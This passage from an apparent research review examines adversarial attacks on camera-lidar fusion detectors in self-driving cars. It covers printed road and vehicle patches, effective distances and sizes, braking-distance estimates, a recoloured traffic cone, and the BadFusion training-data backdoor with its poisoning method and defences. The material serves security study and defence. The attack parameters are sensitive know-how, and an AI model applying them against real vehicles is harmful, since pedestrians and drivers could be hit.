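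But the evidence is one retrained model and a visual comparison of heatmaps. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether the new model passed the threshold of 3 for object sensitivity, and they did not test it with a road patch. If its mAP still fell by, say, 15% instead of 38%, the detector would still be unsafe despite the better heatmap. They also do not report the retrained model's accuracy on clean data, so it is unknown whether the change reduced it.

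The table has no result for TransFusion retrained with a Swin Transformer. If the retrained detector became globally sensitive, the backbone alone would explain the difference. If it remained object-sensitive, global sensitivity would require both the Swin Transformer and fusion on a BEV map, and the existing results are consistent with either outcome.

BEV fusion plausibly contributes to the vulnerability. A patch might distort the distances that BEVFusion-MIT predicts for the patch's own pixels, so that image features from a spot 7 metres ahead are placed among objects much farther along the same line of sight. The convolutional layers that process the fused map could then spread the disturbance to neighbouring squares. Both effects are possible with any backbone. TransFusion should be less exposed to them because it proposes objects from lidar alone. Nobody has tested this account. If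 it is right, a road patch should do most harm to objects directly behind it, even with a ResNet50 backbone.

Zhu and colleagues provide some direct evidence about BEV maps. They compared BEVFormer, which builds a BEV map, with DETR3D, which does not. Both are camera-only detectors with a ResNet101 backbone. When they changed each pixel by at most a tenth of one brightness level, BEVFormer's mAP fell from 37.0% to 15.7% and DETR3D's from 34.7% to 19.5%. In a separate measurement, a stronger attack changed the backbone's output features by almost the same amount in both detectors. The extra damage to BEVFormer must therefore have arisen after the backbone, and Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the BEV map. In one example, the attack produced strong signals in empty parts of the map, which the detector reported as objects.

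This finding does not contradict the backbone experiment, because the failures differ. BEVFormer reported objects that were not there after an attack on the whole image, whereas the road patch made the BEVFusion models miss real ones. The weakness also depended on the attack. With one patch pattern for all objects of a class, BEVFormer did slightly better than DETR3D, probably because it also uses features from earlier frames. Neither detector uses lidar, so the comparison concerns BEV maps in general and does not show what happens when the map also contains lidar features.

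According to Zhu and colleagues, BEVFusion-MIT lost more than TransFusion to patches on objects because it uses the image at an earlier stage. But if they used the published models, the two detectors also had different backbones, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

Cheng and colleagues recommend ResNet50 as the safer backbone. On their evidence, it may protect a detector against patches on the road, but it does not protect against a patch on the object itself. TransFusion and DeepInteraction both use ResNet50, and they ended with the two lowest scores of the six detectors in the test on the vehicle ahead.

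## Camera-only attacks outside the dataset: printed patches, distance and moving vehicles

The patches in the previous section were digital edits to nuScenes images. A printed patch also has to work despite the changes that printing, daylight and a camera lens introduce, and its size and position in the image change when the camera is on a moving car. Cheng and colleagues tested some of these conditions with a printed road patch, a driving simulator, and patches of several sizes at several distances.

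### A printed patch and borrowed lidar data

For the physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed an intersection, computed a road patch against BEVFusion-PKU and printed it at 2 by 2.5 metres. Their camera was an iPhone 13 on a 1.5-metre tripod, set up to match the front camera in nuScenes. They took 30 nuScenes frames in which pedestrians cross a road, asked three volunteers to stand in similar positions, and replaced the front image in each frame with a new photograph. They recorded no new lidar data and left each frame's original lidar data and other five camera images unchanged.

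| Pedestrian | Score, original nuScenes image | Score, new photograph without patch | Score, new photograph with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.693 | 0.194 |
| 2 | 0.674 | 0.642 | 0.219 |
| 3 | 0.659 | 0.681 | 0.237 |
| Average | 0.673 | 0.672 | 0.217 |

All three averages with the patch are below the detection threshold of 0.3. These figures correspond to a session at 6 p.m. In another session at 9 a.m., the patch lowered the average score from 0.663 to 0.253, so it worked in more than one lighting condition.

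The scores without the patch are almost the same as those for the original images, so swapping the photographs did not by itself harm detection. The pattern therefore still worked after being printed and photographed, even when the detector also received lidar points from people standing in roughly the right places.

This experiment can't show what would have happened with a lidar at the scene, because the lidar points came from other people and small differences in position matter. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a volunteer 10 metres away who stood 30 centimetres to one side of the original pedestrian would appear 21 pixels from that pedestrian's lidar points. A person half a metre wide fills only 35 pixels at that distance. BEVFusion-PKU evidently worked on clean images despite any mismatch, but the mismatch may still have weakened agreement between the sensors and made the attack easier.

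The lidar also never recorded the printed sheet. A flat sheet on the road would hardly change the positions of the points, but its ink and material could change the echo strength, which lidars also record. This omission is probably a smaller problem than the mismatch in position.

Cheng and colleagues compared the patch with bare road, not with an ordinary printed sheet of the same size. Patches of random noise hid no vehicles from AVOD, so an ordinary sheet is unlikely to have had the same effect, but nobody checked this for BEVFusion-PKU. The printed result is also no evidence that road patches work against the four fusion detectors that resisted them in the digital test.

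### Matching sensor data in a simulator

CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, can produce camera images and lidar points from the same virtual street, which removes the mismatch. Cheng and colleagues arranged its sensors as in nuScenes and ran BEVFusion-PKU on the data without retraining the model. They computed a patch of the same size for a spot 7 metres ahead of the car, then tested it with different pedestrians. The patch reduced pedestrian AP from 0.457 to 0.184, a loss of 60%. Across four simulated times of day, the loss ranged from 53% to 66%.

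Matching lidar data therefore did not cancel the attack. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the detector already performed poorly in the simulator without the attack. BEVFusion-PKU had an AP of 0.990 for pedestrians in the nuScenes scene with the traffic light, more than twice its clean score in the simulator. It was trained on real recordings, and simulated data probably differ from them. If a detector barely recognises a pedestrian, even a weak attack may make it miss that pedestrian.

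### How far a road patch reaches

Cheng and colleagues tested a larger road patch, 3 metres wide and 5 metres long, at different distances, again on BEVFusion-PKU. The next table gives the percentage of AP that the detector lost. The pixel counts are estimates for a camera mounted 1.5 metres above the road with a focal length of 700 pixels.

| Distance to the patch (m) | Pixels covered (estimate) | Loss of mAP | Loss for pedestrians | Loss for motor vehicles and trailers |
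|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 42,000 | 65% | 48% | 32% |
| 7.5 | 33,000 | 63% | 62% | 54% |
| 8.0 | 26,000 | 70% | 76% | 84% |
| 8.5 | 22,000 | 71% | 66% | 3% |
| 9.0 | 18,000 | 59% | 52% | 0% |
| 9.5 | 15,000 | 9% | 17% | 2% |
| 10.0 | 13,000 | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The attack almost stops working as the distance increases from 9.0 to 9.5 metres. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because a more distant patch looks smaller and so alters fewer pixels. That explanation fits the general trend but not the sudden drop. The patch does about as much damage at 9 metres as at 7, even though it has lost more than half of its pixels. The drop comes over the next half metre, where the patch loses only a sixth of them.

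The smaller patch in the previous section is also evidence against this explanation. At 7 metres, that 2 by 2.5 metre patch covers about 11,000 pixels, slightly fewer than the large patch at 10 metres. Yet it reduced the same detector's mAP by 57%, while the large patch at 10 metres had almost no effect. Changing the assumed focal length or camera height would scale both pixel counts equally, so the comparison doesn't depend on either. One result per distance isn't enough to tell whether the patch's position on the road matters in itself or the optimisation happened to do badly at the two longest distances.

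At a distance of 8 metres, the patch reduced mAP by 48% to 70% when turned by up to 15 degrees. The overall loss is a better guide than the result for any one class, because single-class results were erratic. Motor vehicles and trailers, for example, lost 84% of their AP with the patch straight ahead but only 1% when it was turned by 5 degrees. The range limit of about 9 metres is based on results from only one detector.

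### How large a patch on a vehicle must be

Cheng and colleagues tested patches attached to a vehicle against DeepInteraction in the simulator. They computed the patches in one scene and tested them in another. The table gives the target vehicle's detection score.

| Distance to the vehicle (m) | No patch | 1 × 1 m patch | 1 × 0.5 m patch | 0.5 × 0.5 m patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.711 | 0.074 | 0.081 | 0.146 |
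| 6 | 0.726 | 0.112 | 0.108 | 0.144 |
| 8 | 0.682 | 0.105 | 0.137 | 0.191 |
| 10 | 0.643 | 0.127 | 0.242 | 0.402 |
| 15 | 0.655 | 0.146 | 0.480 | 0.626 |

The number of pixels the patch covers explains these results well. An upright square patch with sides of s metres, at a distance of Z metres, covers about (f·s/Z)² pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. Doubling both the size and the distance leaves this number unchanged. With a focal length of 700 pixels, the half-metre patch at 5 metres and the one-metre patch at 10 metres both cover 4,900 pixels, and they lowered the score by 79% and 80%. At 15 metres, the half-metre patch covers only about 540 pixels and lowered the score by 4%.

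An attacker can therefore use a larger patch to attack from farther away, as long as the vehicle has room for it. The shape matters less, and Cheng and colleagues point out that a patch can be rectangular or irregular, for instance with a gap that leaves the number plate visible.

### What these distances mean for a moving car

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is

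v²/(2a) = 13.9²/(2 · 4) ≈ 24 metres

The large road patch worked only within about 9 metres. To stop for a pedestrian standing beside the patch, a car must start braking 15 metres before it reaches that range, while the detector can still find the pedestrian. From 9 metres away, the car reaches the patch in 0.65 seconds, and a tracker could keep estimating the pedestrian's position for part of that time. An attack would do more harm if the pedestrian stepped into the road late or the car released its brakes once the detection disappeared.

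At the same braking rate, a car can stop within 9 metres only if it is travelling at about 31 km/h or less. The road patch is therefore most dangerous to slow or stationary cars. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a car that stops behind another at an intersection or in a car park, fails to detect it and hits it when setting off. They also mention congested traffic, where cars often follow less than 8 metres apart.

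A patch on a vehicle works from farther away, but the one-metre patch would probably be too small at 24 metres. It would cover about 850 pixels, as many as the half-metre patch at 12 metres. The half-metre patch lowered the score by 37% at 10 metres and by 4% at 15 metres, so DeepInteraction would probably still detect the vehicle in time. A 1.6-metre-square patch, which would fit on the back of a truck, would cover as many pixels at 24 metres as the one-metre patch does at 15 metres, where it lowered the score by 78%. These estimates are extrapolated from a single simulated test, and a real vehicle at 24 metres would also return fewer lidar points.

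Cheng and colleagues expect tracking and motion prediction to fail too, because the patch affects every frame. They scored each frame separately and ran no tracker, so their experiments don't test this. At 50 km/h the road patch would affect only the last fraction of a second, so their expectation is more plausible for a waiting car than for a moving one.

They did not test a complete vehicle either, citing cost and safety. A full simulated drive was difficult because the open-source driving systems available to them, Apollo and Autoware, use decision-level fusion instead of the designs under attack. The attacks also need white-box access, which would be harder to get if carmakers kept their models secret.

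### A recoloured cone with its lidar history

A test on single images also leaves out earlier lidar sweeps, which modern detectors often merge with the current one into a denser point cloud. In November 2026, Cui and colleagues included these sweeps in *AdvMTO*, the virtual traffic cone study that the previous section used to compare detectors. In addition to the current sweep, BEVFusion-MIT received nine earlier ones and DeepInteraction received ten.

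A stationary cone appears in every lidar sweep, but the moving car sees it from a slightly different place each time. Cui and colleagues therefore computed the cone's lidar points separately for each past position of the car. Leaving an object out of the earlier sweeps makes it unrealistically easy to hide. BEVFusion-MIT gave the unaltered cone a score of 0.327 when it was only in the current sweep, compared with 0.443 when the earlier sweeps also contained it.

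The colour changes described in the previous section altered only the front camera image, but they hid the cone from DeepInteraction at every position and from BEVFusion-MIT at 23% of positions. DeepInteraction missed the cone even though it received up to eleven sweeps of correct lidar points, with as many as 34 points on the cone in each.

Random colours that changed the image about as much as the computed pattern left the cone's scores at 0.563 for DeepInteraction and 0.450 for BEVFusion-MIT, slightly above those for the original cone. The computed pattern therefore caused the drop in scores, rather than the cone's unusual colouring. Cui and colleagues also tested the attack with colour changes limited to 8% of the full range instead of 40%. The cone's score still fell by 76% for DeepInteraction. For BEVFusion-MIT it fell by 15%, compared with 17% at the higher limit.

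Other versions of the attack moved parts of the cone's surface by up to 10 centimetres. This alters the lidar points as well as the image, so these are not single-sensor attacks:

| Change to the cone | DeepInteraction: score | DeepInteraction: cones missed | BEVFusion-MIT: score | BEVFusion-MIT: cones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.338 | 34% | 0.243 | 60% |
| Shape and colours | 0.017 | 100% | 0.180 | 81% |

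The untouched lidar data did much to protect BEVFusion-MIT. The detector missed fewer than a quarter of the cones when only their colours changed, but four fifths when their shape changed too. DeepInteraction got no such protection from lidar.

The attack was white-box, and the tests used only the 181 of 450 positions where DeepInteraction, BEVFusion-MIT and the camera-only BEVFormer all detected the original cone. The cone stood 6.5 metres ahead, far less than the braking distance at 50 km/h. Cui and colleagues also optimised a cone for several viewing angles, and DeepInteraction's score stayed at or below 0.051 from 5 to 10 metres. That cone's shape may have been changed as well as its colours, so the result doesn't show the range at which colour changes alone work. Cui and colleagues leave making a real cone and testing with real sensors to future work.

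### Printed and closed-loop tests without lidar

Several recent camera attacks come closer to real driving, but they target detectors or driving systems that don't use lidar. Their success rates are therefore not evidence about fusion, though the attacks show which obstacles an attacker can overcome when no second sensor interferes.

White-box access is one such obstacle. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered a full-size Audi with a printed pattern and photographed it with six cameras arranged as in nuScenes. They computed the pattern against one version of BEVFormer and tested it on three other detectors. On average, these detectors missed the camouflaged car in 51% of the cases where they had found it in its normal paint. The pattern disturbs the camera features around the car on the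 bird's-eye-view map. BEVFusion-MIT also builds such a map, so the pattern might affect it too, but its map would also contain intact lidar features.

The missing lidar matters even more for attacks that create or move objects. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) printed posters that look like road surface but make camera-only detectors report a vehicle. The posters succeeded in 49% of attempts in sunlight and 20% indoors. The team had a lidar but used it only to label training data. Its points would have shown a flat road where the camera detector reported a vehicle.

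Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, followed an attack's effects through tracking, prediction and planning. They digitally applied a fixed pattern to vehicles in nuScenes recordings. As the viewing angle changed, the detected box drifted by an average of half a metre over three frames, so the vehicle seemed to be cutting in. This caused hard braking (at least 3 metres per second squared) in 55% of cases with one set of tracking and planning software and 62% with another. The pattern hardly worked on detectors other than the one it was computed for. Lidar measures a vehicle's position directly and largely determined where the boxes went in AVOD, so fusion might well prevent such drift. Ju and colleagues mention fusion as a possible defence but did not test it.

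*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test, filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h, in which a patch on a sheet of A4 paper hid a standing pedestrian from 2D image detectors at close range. At that speed, the car could stop in half a metre.

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle acts on the output of its networks, and its movements determine what the sensors record next. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran such tests in CARLA on three complete driving programs that use cameras but no lidar. Patches meant to stop the car often worked on more than one program. Patches meant to steer it off course faced an extra obstacle in some programs, where a controller or a rule based on GPS overruled the misled network. An error in a network's output, such as the low detection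 scores in the fusion experiments, therefore does not always cause a driving error. Wong and colleagues also list three programs that combine cameras with lidar (TransFuser, InterFuser and LAV) but did not attack them.

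## Camera triggers planted during training

The attacks described so far all target a finished model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead tampers with some of the model's training data. The detector then works normally until a specific pattern, called the trigger, appears in view, which causes it to make an error the attacker chose in advance. The trigger can be as plain as a coloured sticker, because the detector has learned to respond to it.

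Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe *BadFusion*, presented at the AI conference IJCAI, as the first study of backdoors that reach camera–lidar detectors through the camera alone. Earlier backdoors for 3D detectors mostly used lidar triggers, which must be large for a sparse lidar to register them. One team mounted a 1.1-metre-long cargo bag, or a ball with a 40-centimetre radius, on a car's roof. A small sticker is far less conspicuous, but the detector must recognise it after fusion.

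### How false labels teach a detector to follow the camera

To poison a training example, the attacker pastes the trigger onto a car in the image and replaces the car's correct box with a false one. The lidar points stay as they are. Developers who train on this dataset unknowingly minimise

Σ L(f(l, x′), y′) + Σ L(f(l, x), y)

where the first sum covers the poisoned examples and the second the clean ones. Here f is the detector, L is its usual loss, l is the lidar data, x is the original image and y is the correct label. The altered image is x′ and the false label is y′.

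The lidar points on a poisoned car look like those on any other car, so the network can only use the trigger to determine which label to output. To reduce its loss on both clean and poisoned examples, the network has to learn to let the image override the lidar data whenever the trigger appears. Intact lidar data therefore offer little protection against the attack.

### What fusion leaves of a trigger

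The detectors in this study, including MVX-Net and EPNet, attach image features to individual lidar points. Parts of the trigger with no matching lidar point are lost, so the 3D part of the network may receive much less of the trigger than the camera recorded.

How much of the trigger survives depends on the sensors. *Sparse Dense Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2023) estimates that the matched positions cover only a hundredth to a thousandth of an object's area in the image. At that density, at most about two of the 225 pixels in Chaturvedi and colleagues' 15 × 15 trigger would survive. KITTI's 64-laser lidar is denser. The car with 238 points in the frustum example would fill roughly 2,100 pixels at 25 metres, or about nine pixels for every lidar point.

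The surviving pixels also change from scan to scan because the lidar points fall in slightly different places. If a trigger has equal numbers of black and white pixels and two survive at random, the network receives two black pixels about a quarter of the time, two white ones another quarter, and one of each otherwise. It would have to learn that all three combinations indicate the trigger, even though many ordinary cars are black or white.

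Chaturvedi and colleagues call these two problems sparsity and inconsistency. Their account is a little too strict. An image network computes each feature from a neighbourhood of pixels, so a lidar point just beside the trigger can still pick up part of it.

### A trigger designed for the matching step

The BadFusion trigger is a single colour, so it looks the same whichever of its pixels are kept during fusion. It sits on the part of the car where lidar points are densest, so more of its pixels match a lidar point and are kept. An appendix to the extended version of *BadFusion* reports that usually 25 to 35 of the trigger's 225 pixels had a matching lidar point.

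The attacker has the lidar data when preparing the training set, but not when another car later drives past the sticker. The team therefore trained an ordinary image detector to predict the densest region from the camera image alone. Using these predictions instead of the lidar data lowered the attack's success rate by less than 2 percentage points on every detector.

The attack poisoned 15% of the KITTI training data and was tested on MVX-Net, EPNet and Focals Conv-F, which adds image features only to the lidar features it scores as important. It was compared with three ordinary image triggers of the same size and poisoning rate: BadDet and UntarOD, which come from attacks on 2D object detectors, and OptimizedTrigger, which was first designed for image classifiers.

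In the main test, the false labels made each car's box 75% smaller. The success rate is the share of boxes that shrank when the trigger appeared. A box that has lost three quarters of its volume overlaps the true box by at most 25%, far below KITTI's usual 70% threshold, so a successful attack should also lower the mAP.

| Detector | Trigger | Attack success (%) | mAP without trigger (%) | mAP with trigger (%) |
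|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | BadFusion | 95.28 | 88.65 | 3.05 |
| MVX-Net | OptimizedTrigger | 49.49 | 18.90 | 21.12 |
| MVX-Net | UntarOD | 46.74 | 64.98 | 37.57 |
| MVX-Net | BadDet | 39.32 | 36.14 | 48.21 |
| Focals Conv-F | BadFusion | 90.54 | 95.13 | 28.00 |
| Focals Conv-F | OptimizedTrigger | 5.45 | 94.74 | 95.02 |
| Focals Conv-F | UntarOD | 7.89 | 93.76 | 93.23 |
| Focals Conv-F | BadDet | 6.91 | 96.36 | 94.56 |
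| EPNet | BadFusion | 92.44 | 95.65 | 8.30 |
| EPNet | OptimizedTrigger | 95.45 | 95.41 | 6.87 |
| EPNet | UntarOD | 92.03 | 95.26 | 12.90 |
| EPNet | BadDet | 5.93 | 94.54 | 93.76 |

Without poisoning, the detectors scored 93.75%, 94.83% and 94.38%, respectively. BadFusion therefore lowered MVX-Net's score on clean data by about 5 points and did not lower the other two. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have no reason to suspect that Focals Conv-F or EPNet had been poisoned.

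The ordinary triggers failed in a different way on each detector. The false labels seem to have had little effect on Focals Conv-F. MVX-Net learned to shrink boxes whether or not the trigger was present, which is why its clean accuracy collapsed. With OptimizedTrigger and BadDet, it scored higher on cars with the trigger than on cars without it. The success rates of 39% to 49% on MVX-Net therefore come largely from a broken detector that its developers would be unlikely to deploy.

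EPNet is an exception, because two of the ordinary triggers worked on it, one of them slightly better than BadFusion. For each lidar point, EPNet blends the image features around the matching position, so a trigger can affect lidar points that don't land on it. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest that this may explain the result. But BadDet's trigger failed on EPNet too, so blending cannot be the whole explanation.

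In MVX-Net and Focals Conv-F, fusion blocked attacks designed for images alone but not one designed to account for the fusion step. Fusion had similarly stopped naive lidar spoofing but not points placed in a frustum. It blocked the image-only attacks as a side effect of discarding most of the image. The detectors never checked whether the camera and lidar agreed about a car's size.

Fusion designs that keep more of the image may lack even this filter. Liu and colleagues built BEVFusion to preserve the dense camera features that point-by-point matching discards, so an ordinary trigger might survive its fusion step without adaptation. Chaturvedi and colleagues did not test a BEV detector.

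### How sensitive the backdoor is

A larger trigger or more poisoned data did not reliably help. These are the results on MVX-Net:

| Trigger size in training | Data poisoned | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 pixels | 15% | 95.28 |
| 15 × 15 pixels | 20% | 91.52 |
| 20 × 20 pixels | 15% | 62.44 |
| 20 × 20 pixels | 20% | 84.03 |

The team's explanation is that the number of surviving pixels varies more with the larger trigger, so the network receives a less consistent pattern. The choice of poisoned examples also affected the results. In the main test, the team selected examples so that the number of surviving pixels followed a bell curve. With two skewed selections, success fell to 87.01% and 60.57%, and in the second case clean mAP fell to 40.24%. An attacker who cannot run the victim's training would find it hard to predict whether a given dataset will work, although the team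 used the same poisoned dataset on more than one detector.

The trigger's colour and position both seem to matter. When the trigger was mostly one colour with a few pixels of other colours, as in an emoji sticker, BadFusion still succeeded 79.51% of the time on MVX-Net. The three ordinary attacks succeeded 37% to 45% of the time with this kind of trigger, so a nearly uniform colour was not enough by itself.

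### Shrunken cars, missing cars and real stickers

A shrunken box is less dangerous than a missing one, because the planner still has an object to avoid. Chaturvedi and colleagues also tried to make cars disappear, though only from MVX-Net's detections. In the false training labels, they moved the car's box to half or double its true distance instead of deleting it. They argued that a deleted box gives training nothing to optimise. The trigger then made 94.74% of boxes disappear after training with the closer labels and 89.93% with the farther ones.

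All of these tests used triggers pasted into recorded images. On a road, a sticker's size in pixels would depend on its distance from the camera. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a sticker 21 centimetres wide would span about 50 pixels at 3 metres, 15 at 10 metres and 10 at 15 metres. The team tested roughly this range of sizes on a model trained with 15-pixel triggers, and 90% to 98% of attacks still shrank the box. This suggests the attack could work at short range, but the test did not cover changes in light, viewing angle or printed colour.

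A real sticker also stays in one place, whereas the trigger in the experiment could be repositioned by software in every image. All the test cars were classed as easy in KITTI and detected accurately by the clean model. The team expects the attack to fail where too few lidar points land on the trigger. If two cars overlap in the image, the trigger on one may also shrink or remove the other's box.

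### Defences

Chaturvedi and colleagues tested three general defences on MVX-Net. Adding slight noise to the images left the attack's success rate at 94.94%, and JPEG compression to 60% quality left it at 94.98%. Retraining with strong regularisation to push the model's weights far from their poisoned values, then fine-tuning normally, left it at 93.05%.

The first two results are weak evidence of how hard the backdoor is to remove, because mild noise and compression mainly disturb fine detail, and a block of one colour has none. The team did not test methods designed to find backdoors.

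Many of those methods were built for image classifiers and, as *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, assume one label per image, whereas an object detector outputs many boxes. Newer methods are built for object detectors. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) changes the background of an image and checks whether the detections stay unusually constant, which indicates a trigger. This would be harder to apply to a fusion detector, because the new background would no longer match the lidar data. *ODPure* (2026) is designed for a defender who can only query the model and knows nothing about the trigger, which would suit a carmaker that buys its detector from a supplier.

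### Access to the training data

The attacker in BadFusion doesn't need to know the model or control its training, but must change both images and labels. The study describes the number of poisoned samples as small, but according to its appendix, raising the poisoning rate from 15% to 20% added 800 samples. A 15% rate therefore probably means about 2,400 altered cars.

An attacker can plant a trigger through public training data. *BadDepth* (2025), which describes a backdoor in models that estimate distance from camera images, assumes that the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset online and a developer downloads it. This is plausible for a research group or a small company. Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, consider false labels unrealistic for most serious projects, because companies that label their own data control the process closely and projects that use outside labels usually review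 them.

BadFusion's labels should be easy to catch in such a review. A box shrunk by 75% leaves many of the car's lidar points outside it, and a box at double the distance may contain no points. A simple program could search for both errors. The untouched lidar data could therefore expose the attack before training begins, even though they do little to protect the finished detector.

Parsons and Li show that a backdoor can work without false labels. They added a cluster of lidar points to cars in 16 training frames, 0.5% of the total, and left every label correct. When they later placed the cluster on pedestrians and cyclists, the lidar-only detector PointPillars reported 73% of them as cars, compared with 42% for a random cluster planted in the same way. The experiment was simulated and did not involve a camera. BadFusion is the only one of the earlier 3D detector backdoors they review that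 has a trigger in the camera image.

In *MOBA*, the closest follow-up to BadFusion on a fusion detector and largely by the same group, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) moved the trigger from the camera to the lidar. They poisoned only the lidar data in MVX-Net's training set, again with false labels. For the test, they coated a small metal plate with highly reflective titanium dioxide paint, disguised it as a "Baby on Board" sign and fixed it to a real car's rear window. In about 500 recordings with a real camera and lidar, the attack succeeded 95.91% of the time at a poisoning rate of 15%, and 65% at 5%. With plain white paper signs it still succeeded 46% of the time, so part of the effect may not depend on the special paint.

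*MOBA* also reports a 63.26% success rate for BadFusion in these physical tests, but the researchers had added a trigger to the lidar points as well, so the figure does not measure a camera-only backdoor. BadFusion's own trigger has therefore worked only in edited images, while a lidar trigger has fooled the same kind of detector on a real car.

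## Whether a second sensor helps when the first is attacked

Cheng and colleagues argue that the weakest link of a fusion model depends on its most vulnerable sensor. A stronger version of this claim is that a fused detector is as weak as its weakest sensor, which could mean three different things:

- Fusion gives no benefit over the attacked sensor alone. If someone attacks the camera, a camera–lidar detector does no better than a camera-only one.
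- Fusion under attack does worse than the untouched sensor alone. If someone attacks the camera, the vehicle would detect more with lidar and no camera at all.
- An attacker who can choose the sensor gains from having two targets. The fused detector's worst result is worse than that of a detector with one sensor.

Some invented scores show how these can come apart:

| Detector | No attack | Attack on the camera | Attack on the lidar |
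|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Lidar only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Camera and lidar | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Here fusion helps against both attacks. The fused detector scores 0.30 instead of 0.05 when the camera is attacked, and 0.50 instead of 0.35 when the lidar is attacked. But under the camera attack, it does only half as well as lidar alone. An attacker who could choose either sensor would attack the camera and lower the fused detector's score to 0.30, slightly below the 0.35 possible against a lidar-only vehicle. An experiment that supports one version of the claim that fusion helps may therefore provide no evidence about the others.

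### Fused detectors against detectors with only the attacked sensor

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of fused and single-sensor models, and the fused models did better. To make the comparison direct, they used 2D detection, in which a model draws boxes in the image instead of in space. All four models were versions of YOLOv4, an image detector. For the lidar input, they gave each pixel the depth of the nearest lidar point and added a second map showing the distance in the image from each pixel to that point.

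Their early-fusion model stacks these two maps on the three colour channels. The late-fusion model processes the image and the maps in separate networks, then concatenates the features. On the Waymo dataset, they trained every model from scratch, because a network that had already learned from images might ignore the lidar. These are the mAP scores without an attack:

| Input | Waymo | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
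| Camera and lidar, early fusion | 0.361 | 0.478 |
| Camera and lidar, late fusion | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| Camera only | 0.322 | 0.441 |
| Lidar only | 0.238 | 0.323 |

The white-box attacker looks for the change δ to one sensor's data that maximises the detector's loss:

L(f(x₁ + δ ⊙ m, x₂), y), with no component of δ larger than ε

Here x₁ is the data from the attacked sensor, x₂ is the untouched data and y is the correct answer. The mask m allows changes everywhere or only inside the boxes around cars. The change δ alters colour values in an image, or moves each point in lidar data by a limited distance.

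Wang and colleagues plotted mAP against the size of the change for all four combinations of sensor and mask. On 202 Waymo frames, fusion was more robust in every case than a model with only the attacked sensor. When the attacker could change the whole image, early fusion was much more robust than both the camera-only model and late fusion. Early and late fusion hardly differed under the other three attacks, and both did far better than the lidar-only model under lidar attacks. The results on KITTI were similar.

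These results are good evidence that a second sensor can help, but they may not carry over fully to 3D detection. The model can still draw a 2D box from the camera image when the lidar data are false, but a 3D detector usually relies on lidar for distance. The depth map may also have weakened the lidar attacks. Wang and colleagues point out that projecting and interpolating the lidar points smooths out some of the attack's changes, whereas AVOD's bird's-eye-view map preserves them.

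Park and colleagues, responding to an early version of the study from 2020, objected that its model merely joined existing parts, such as a lidar feature extractor and a YOLO model, and was not a proper fusion detector. As evidence, they compared its AP of 60.3 with AVOD's 71.88. They also suggested that the architecture explained why Wang and colleagues had not found the heavy reliance on lidar that Park's team saw in AVOD.

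The objection is partly justified, because a model that makes little use of lidar is a poor test of what lidar contributes. But a lower score alone does not invalidate a comparison between similar models. Wang and colleagues later added AVOD to their experiments and found both of its inputs very vulnerable. This only partly answers the complaint about the choice of model, because AVOD has no obvious single-sensor equivalent. They therefore attacked only the fused version and could not measure how much fusion had helped.

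Zhu and colleagues compared camera-only and fusion 3D detectors under attack on the nuScenes validation set. They changed every pixel of the camera images by a limited amount and left the lidar data intact. The table gives mAP in per cent under a white-box attack that refines the changes over ten steps. The limits on pixel changes are in brightness levels, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Detector | Sensors | No attack | Limit 0.1 | Limit 1 | Limit 8 |
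|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | Camera | 29.8 | 25.4 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| BEVDet | Camera | 29.2 | 17.2 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| BEVFormer | Camera | 37.0 | 15.7 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | Camera and lidar | 68.5 | 62.8 | 30.7 | 7.5 |
| TransFusion | Camera and lidar | 67.2 | 64.4 | 48.7 | 28.3 |

The camera-only detector BEVDet is the fairest comparison for BEVFusion-MIT, because both predict distances from the image and use them to place image features on a map of the ground. With image changes of at most one brightness level, BEVDet lost 89% of its mAP and BEVFusion-MIT lost 55%. The intact lidar data clearly helped, since the fused detectors started with higher scores and lost a smaller share of them.

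Testing with a weak attack can also make lidar look like much better protection than it is. At the limit of 8 levels, BEVFusion-MIT still reached 50.6% when Zhu and colleagues computed the change in a single step, but only 7.5% when they used ten steps.

In some attacks, the second sensor helped very little. A patch on the vehicle ahead lowered the score that TransFusion, a camera–lidar detector, gave that vehicle by almost as much as it lowered the score from BEVFormer, which uses only cameras. Fusion mostly stopped naive lidar spoofing, but at middle distances frustum attacks could create ghost objects in fusion detectors about as widely as in lidar-only ones. Fusion can therefore help against an attack on one sensor, but an attacker who takes the fusion step into account can remove much of the benefit.

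### Fused detectors against the untouched sensor alone

A vehicle's designers may care more about whether adding a camera can leave the vehicle worse off than using lidar alone. To find out, they need the score of a lidar-only version of the same detector, but one widely available figure is misleading.

The lidar-only mAP of 0.692 that Cheng and colleagues list for DeepInteraction comes from a version that still used camera images. DeepInteraction has an encoder, in which image and lidar features exchange information, and a decoder, which uses both sets of features to produce boxes. In the version that scored 0.692, reported in *DeepInteraction* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the decoder used only lidar features, but the encoder had already added image information to them. The full detector scored 0.699, so the difference of 0.7 percentage points does not measure everything the camera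 adds.

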